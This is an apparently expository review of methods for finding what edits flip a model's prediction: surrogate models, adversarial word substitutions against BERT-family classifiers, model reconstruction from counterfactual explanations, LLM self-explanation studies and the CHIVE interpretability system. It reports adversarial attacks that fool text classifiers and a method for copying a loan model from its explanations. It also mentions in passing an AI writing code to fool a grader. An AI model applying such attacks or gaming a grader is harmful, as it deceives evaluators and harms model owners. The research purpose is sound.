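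BERT wasn't trained to copy RoBERTa's answers, as a surrogate usually would be, so a purpose-built surrogate might do better. On the other hand, these edits were often large, and rewriting an article to be about sport instead of business should change any competent classifier's prediction.

Edits that keep the meaning transfer to another model much less often. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) replaced words with others of similar meaning to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The edited texts also made a second type of classifier answer wrongly between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on the dataset, the search method and which classifier the edits were made against.

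The choice of surrogate also matters. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found that edits that flip one model's prediction carry over more often to models of the same type than to models of other types. The rate can also depend on the direction of transfer. Models in the BERT family, for example, were hard to fool with edits found on other types of model. A researcher should therefore measure how often flips carry over from the surrogate to the target, not the reverse.

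These results suggest that a surrogate is most reliable for flips that any good model would make and least reliable for flips that depend on a peculiarity of the target, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to find. If a feature responds to an odd cue that the surrogate never learned, the surrogate won't reveal that cue.

### Rerunning the pairs on the target

The simplest remedy is to run both texts of every pair through the target. Checking 200 pairs takes 400 runs, far fewer than 200 searches on the target would take. Altmeyer and colleagues note that counterfactuals found by searching on the model itself have full fidelity by construction. A pair found with a surrogate is just as valid if it also flips the target's prediction.

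The researcher should then report what fraction of all the pairs from the search survived. If 120 out of 200 survive, the surrogate's flips are right 60% of the time. This is much more informative than 96% agreement on ordinary texts. Leaving out the 80 failures would make the search look perfect.

A pair that fails on the target is still a good starting point for a search there. In the example above, the downward search stopped at a score of 1.15, where the feature was still firing, so a short search on the target could probably take the score below 1.0. The upward search went too far, so the researcher can undo its changes one at a time and check each result on the target. Most of the search then runs on the surrogate, with only the last few steps on the target.

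The failures can also improve the surrogate. Each one is a text near the boundary that the surrogate gets wrong, and adding it to the training data with the target's output corrects the boundary there. Once the surrogate has learned that the feature still fires at 1.15, its cutoff has to move below that. The next search may stop at 1.1 and produce another correction. Kalibhat and colleagues used a similar loop, revising their rules in response to the surrogate's mistakes.

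Text varies in many ways, so correcting the surrogate's boundary for one kind of edit may leave it wrong for another, or even make it worse. Keeping the original texts in the training set helps limit this. The researcher also needs to measure the improvement on new starting texts, because a surrogate may memorise its past failures without getting better on other texts.

### Training on boundary points

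A researcher can train the surrogate on boundary points from the start instead of waiting for failures. Dissanayake and Dutta studied this in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) for models such as those that decide on loans. When such a model rejects an applicant, it may also supply a counterfactual, and someone who collects enough of these can build a close copy of the model.

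A counterfactual gives more information than an ordinary example. If it is the closest possible one and the boundary is smooth, the line from the original input to the counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so the pair shows both the boundary's location and its orientation there.

Adding the counterfactuals to the training data as ordinary accepted applications moves the surrogate's boundary. Training tends to keep the boundary some distance from the examples on either side. If many accepted examples lie on the target's boundary, the surrogate's boundary shifts towards the rejected side, and the surrogate accepts applications that the target would reject.

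Dissanayake and Dutta changed the training penalty to prevent this. If p is the surrogate's probability of acceptance for a counterfactual, the penalty with their usual setting works out as:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big) & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The penalty is 0.51 at a probability of 0.1, 0.02 at 0.4, and zero from 0.5 upwards. The surrogate therefore has to place the counterfactual on or beyond the boundary, but the penalty does not reward placing it further inside. The standard penalty, −ln p, is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

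The table shows average fidelity after 400 queries for a surrogate with the same structure as the target. The researchers measured fidelity on real test records and on random inputs.

| Dataset | Test records, standard | Test records, new penalty | Random inputs, standard | Random inputs, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Criminal records | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
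| Credit card defaults | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home equity loans | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

On test records for credit card defaults, the share of disagreements fell from 11% to 1%. But these figures are again averages over many inputs, so they don't measure how much the method helps near the boundary, where it should help most.

The method also needs counterfactuals that are close to the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta tried several ways of generating them on the home equity data. One used a second model to keep the counterfactuals realistic, but the counterfactuals it produced were often well inside the accepted region. With 200 queries of this kind, the new penalty raised fidelity on test records from 78% to 82% but lowered it on random inputs from 85% to 78%. Edits written by language models may have the same problem, since they often change more than necessary. It is probably best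 to shrink each edit, checking it against the target model, before using it as a boundary point.

Covering an entire boundary takes a great many points. For a boundary that curves outwards everywhere, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the expected error after n queries shrinks roughly in proportion to:

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

Here d is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error takes four times as many points with five dimensions and about a thousand times as many with 21. The error fell faster than this in the paper's experiments. Still, language models represent each token with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a surrogate for a learned feature can realistically be accurate only around the kinds of text that matter to the researcher.

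Two papers apply the same idea to language model distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) explains that when the student has only a few examples, many different boundaries fit them. Counterfactuals act as "boundary-near pegs" that hold the student's boundary close to the teacher's. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends this to answering questions about a passage. It reports that distillation is especially hard for examples near the teacher's boundary, where the teacher's preferred answer has only a small lead over the alternatives. It pairs those examples with counterfactuals to give the student more guidance.

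### Boundaries that the surrogate never leads to

Rerunning the pairs catches false flips, but it can't reveal a real boundary that the search never approached. Suppose the invented feature fires on both "sorry" and "pitiful", but the surrogate has learned only about "sorry". Every pair that replaces "sorry" with "glad" will pass the rerun, so the survival rate could be 100%. But the surrogate predicts that the feature is already off for "The road is in a pitiful state", so no search for edits that switch it off will change "pitiful" to "good". Refitting won't help either, because there are no failures to learn from.

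The survival rate therefore measures precision, but finding what the search has missed requires measuring recall. A researcher can do this by using some of the runs to test edits chosen without the surrogate. If 2,000 such edits produce 50 real flips and the surrogate predicted 20 of them, its recall is 40%, whatever its survival rate.

Such an estimate covers only the kinds of edits the researcher tries. If none of the 2,000 edits adds or removes "pitiful", the estimate will miss the second word. It helps to also run the target on unedited texts that the surrogate confidently classifies as inactive. A single text about a pitiful road would show that the surrogate is missing part of the feature, and a search on the target could start from that text.

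## Whether language models can predict what would flip a prediction

A language model might not need a separate surrogate, because we can ask the model itself what change to a text would have changed its answer. This takes one request and no fitting. Researchers call the proposed edit a self-generated counterfactual. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such edits early on and found that their reliability depended heavily on the model and the dataset. If current models could do this well, much of the searching in the earlier sections would be unnecessary, but nearly all the evidence concerns a model's answers, not its learned features.

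### A test with a known boundary

Ordinary text has too many possible edits for anyone to establish which is the smallest that flips a prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using three small tables, each containing every combination of a few properties. The income table combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. The other two covered 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients. A template turned each row into a short text, and the model predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, the house cost more than $1.5 million, or the patient had heart disease. The researchers collected a prediction for every row, so they knew exactly where each model's boundary lay, whether or not its predictions were correct.

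They then asked the model to revise each row so that its own prediction would change. To judge validity, they looked up the model's prediction for the revised row, which it had made in a separate conversation. They measured the size of an edit as the average change across the p properties, each divided by its range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

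Ages in the income table run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. Changing a person's age from 30 to 40 and leaving education alone therefore has a size of (10/79)/2, or about 0.06. The excess distance is how much further an edit went than it had to:

$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

Here z_M is the closest row with the opposite prediction. If an edit has size 0.18 and 0.02 would have been enough to flip the prediction, the excess distance is 0.16.

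One prompt was for any revision that would change the prediction, and the other was for the smallest such revision and included instructions for calculating the distance. The table gives averages over seven models, with excess distances calculated only from valid edits.

| Data | Validity, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
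| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the prompt allowed any edit, the models nearly always changed the prediction, but their edits were much larger than necessary. To push a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, one with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit shows little beyond the familiar fact that bigger houses cost more. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits failed to change the prediction. The models found an exact smallest edit in 2.9% of cases when any edit was allowed and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest.

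If a model's estimate of its own decision boundary is rough but unbiased, edits intended to land just past the boundary should cross it about half the time. Validity was between 20% and 36%, which suggests that the edits were consistently too small. The low excess distances in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because a tiny edit usually flips the prediction only when the original row was already close to the boundary.

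### Why the small edits failed

One possible explanation for these failures is that the models have no stable decision boundary. To check this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 reword the income question in 50 ways and collected Llama 3.3 70B's predictions for each version. The predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. Instability therefore can't be the main cause, at least for this model and this table. Rewording the request for an edit and using three other distance measures didn't remove the problem either.

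Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why the models miss the smallest edit. In a separate test, the models had to pick which of four rows was closest to a given one, and the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time. o3 made no mistakes on that test but found the smallest edit for only 24% of the houses.

The models may not have been predicting their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from one of the DeepSeek-R1 models on the house data. The model never explicitly considered how it would answer the revised question, and it often treated the boundary as belonging to some other model. When they prompted it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits before choosing one, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance got slightly worse. They point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would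 do in a separate conversation.

### The same request on ordinary text

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports a similar test on seven open models and six text datasets. The results depended mostly on the task. On short film reviews, six of the seven models wrote edits that changed their own answer at least 84% of the time. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time on school mathematics problems, where the edit had to produce a particular new answer.

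In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the initial weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the revised problem. The models had to answer without writing out their working, so some of these failures are probably arithmetic mistakes and only weak evidence about self-knowledge.

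The experiment also showed why the second prediction needs a new conversation. When the original answer and the request for an edit stayed in the context, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 13% to 61%, and Gemma 2 27B's rose from 6% to 85%. The conversation indicated which answer the researchers wanted, so many of these apparent flips came from that information rather than from the edit.

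*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, compares ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits flipped its own judgment of a film review 3% of the time, and the largest Qwen model's edits did so 94% of the time. Across all tasks and prompts, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to list the decisive words first can make its edits look like better explanations without making them more accurate. The edits usually stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked, but they didn't reliably flip more predictions.

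The three studies agree that a model's prediction of what would change its answer is often wrong, so it needs checking. They seem to disagree about whether larger models do better, since Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but this is probably because the tasks differ. Changing "dull" to "engaging" in a film review would change almost any competent judge's verdict, so a larger model can succeed through its knowledge of English. To find the exact age at which it starts predicting a high income, a model needs information about its own behavior.

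### What newer models' explanations predict

All of these models are old. The newest in the table test were GPT-4.1 and o3, from April 2025. The test also included Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and two DeepSeek-R1 models. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the September 2026 study used models that were about two years old at the time.

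Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on an easier task. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question that differed in at most two properties, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

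$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 6/20, or 30%.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests a little self-knowledge. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that it shouldn't actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

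These results are more encouraging than the table test, but they don't contradict it, because nobody asked these newer models for the smallest edit that would change the answer. An explanation can improve someone's predictions on average without helping them find the exact point at which the answer changes.

### CHIVE: measuring flips in real conversations

Tables and film reviews cover only a few kinds of behaviour. In Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), *Would This Change Your Answer?*, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme built a system called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it. It has four steps:

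1. **Sample.** The target model responds 30 times to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

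*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about a model's explanation of itself. Even with 30 responses, a measured rate near 50% is typically off by about nine percentage points.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

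Replacing only "min" with "offset" cut the error rate to about 7%, and replacing only "max" with "a" cut it to about 17%, so the mistake mostly depends on the two names appearing together. The names "upper" and "lower" still produced errors 57% of the time, which means the model was responding to what the names suggest and not just to those two words. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference.

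Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as the truth rather than the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The false claims aren't easy to dismiss, since each describes an edit that the agent thought worth testing.

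### Reading the activations didn't help

The researchers used these claims to test whether looking inside a model helps to predict what will change its behaviour. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some versions it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations on that conversation:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
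- A natural-language autoencoder describes the model's internal state at a token in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a token, with their descriptions.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each number is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
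|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, and for different limits on how often the predictor could use a tool.

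The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for three of 479 true claims. The output was also sometimes misleading. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" although the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

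Karvonen and colleagues stress that their test is only a proxy. Anyone who can run the target model can simply try the edit, but people most need these tools when they can't check the answer that way. They add in a summary of the work that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do under that rule. The researchers still find the result discouraging for cases that are harder to check, and recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence.

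This result is fairly narrow evidence in the dispute about learned features. The predictor received a list of the features that the sparse autoencoder found active in the original text, but no information about how they responded to the edited text. The result is therefore evidence against guessing an edit's effect from a list of active features, but not against measuring that effect.

### Training on measured flips

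The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit, and trained the model to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus. They also trained Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself, which tests whether the training can work without a stronger model.

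Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some from a different source of conversations, and did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 given the same material. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, a task the training didn't include. In one version, users asked whether someone had behaved badly and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3 8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it was right in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 91% of cases where it hadn't.

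The gains were uneven. When the hint was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, the trained Qwen3 8B still wrongly identified the hint as influential in 53% of the cases where it had made no difference. Qwen3.5 397B almost never wrongly identified a hint as influential, but even after training it identified only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential suggested answers.

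Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits. They misled stronger models because they described specific edits confidently but were often wrong.

A model could get better at predicting itself through training without being able to observe its own workings. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. Each time, the model being predicted did no better than the other model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports the opposite for the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time without training and 83.4% with it, while Llama reached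 58.1% after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before any inside knowledge can give it an advantage, and that this learning takes far more data when the behaviours are varied.

### Using a model as its own surrogate

This evidence can be read pessimistically, as showing that language models can't identify their own decision boundaries, or optimistically, as showing that they hadn't been trained to and improve quickly once they are. These readings are compatible, but they suggest different uses.

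Without such training, a model is useful for proposing edits but not for judging them. Its large edits are a better starting point than its attempts at the smallest edit, which failed most of the time with no sign of which ones had failed. In the table test, about 97% of the large edits flipped the prediction. Each edit that did so gives a pair of texts on opposite sides of the boundary, and a search can then shrink the edit. If the edit changes one property with 20 possible values, and the prediction flips only once along the way, repeatedly halving the range finds the boundary in about five runs.

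A trained model is a surrogate, so it has the weaknesses that the previous section described. CHIVE's claims leave out every edit that changed the behaviour's frequency by between 15 and 50 percentage points, so the results don't show how well the models predict moderate effects. A search for the smallest edit is likely to produce many moderate effects. The training is also expensive. The investigations for Qwen3 8B cost about $26,000, which makes sense only for someone who needs a great many predictions or can't run the target later.

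Training can also change the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict, while its claims describe the model as it was before training. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's responses. This kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions. If self-knowledge gives no advantage, a different model trained on the same measurements would serve equally well as the surrogate, and the target could stay as it is.

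There is less evidence for learned features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B from the features' directions. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with existing descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 on new features and Qwen3 8B scored 70. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored 77, so having similar internal representations may matter more than being the same model. The researchers warn that such self-descriptions always need checking against experiments when the stakes are high. For a single feature in an open model, that check only requires running the edited text once.
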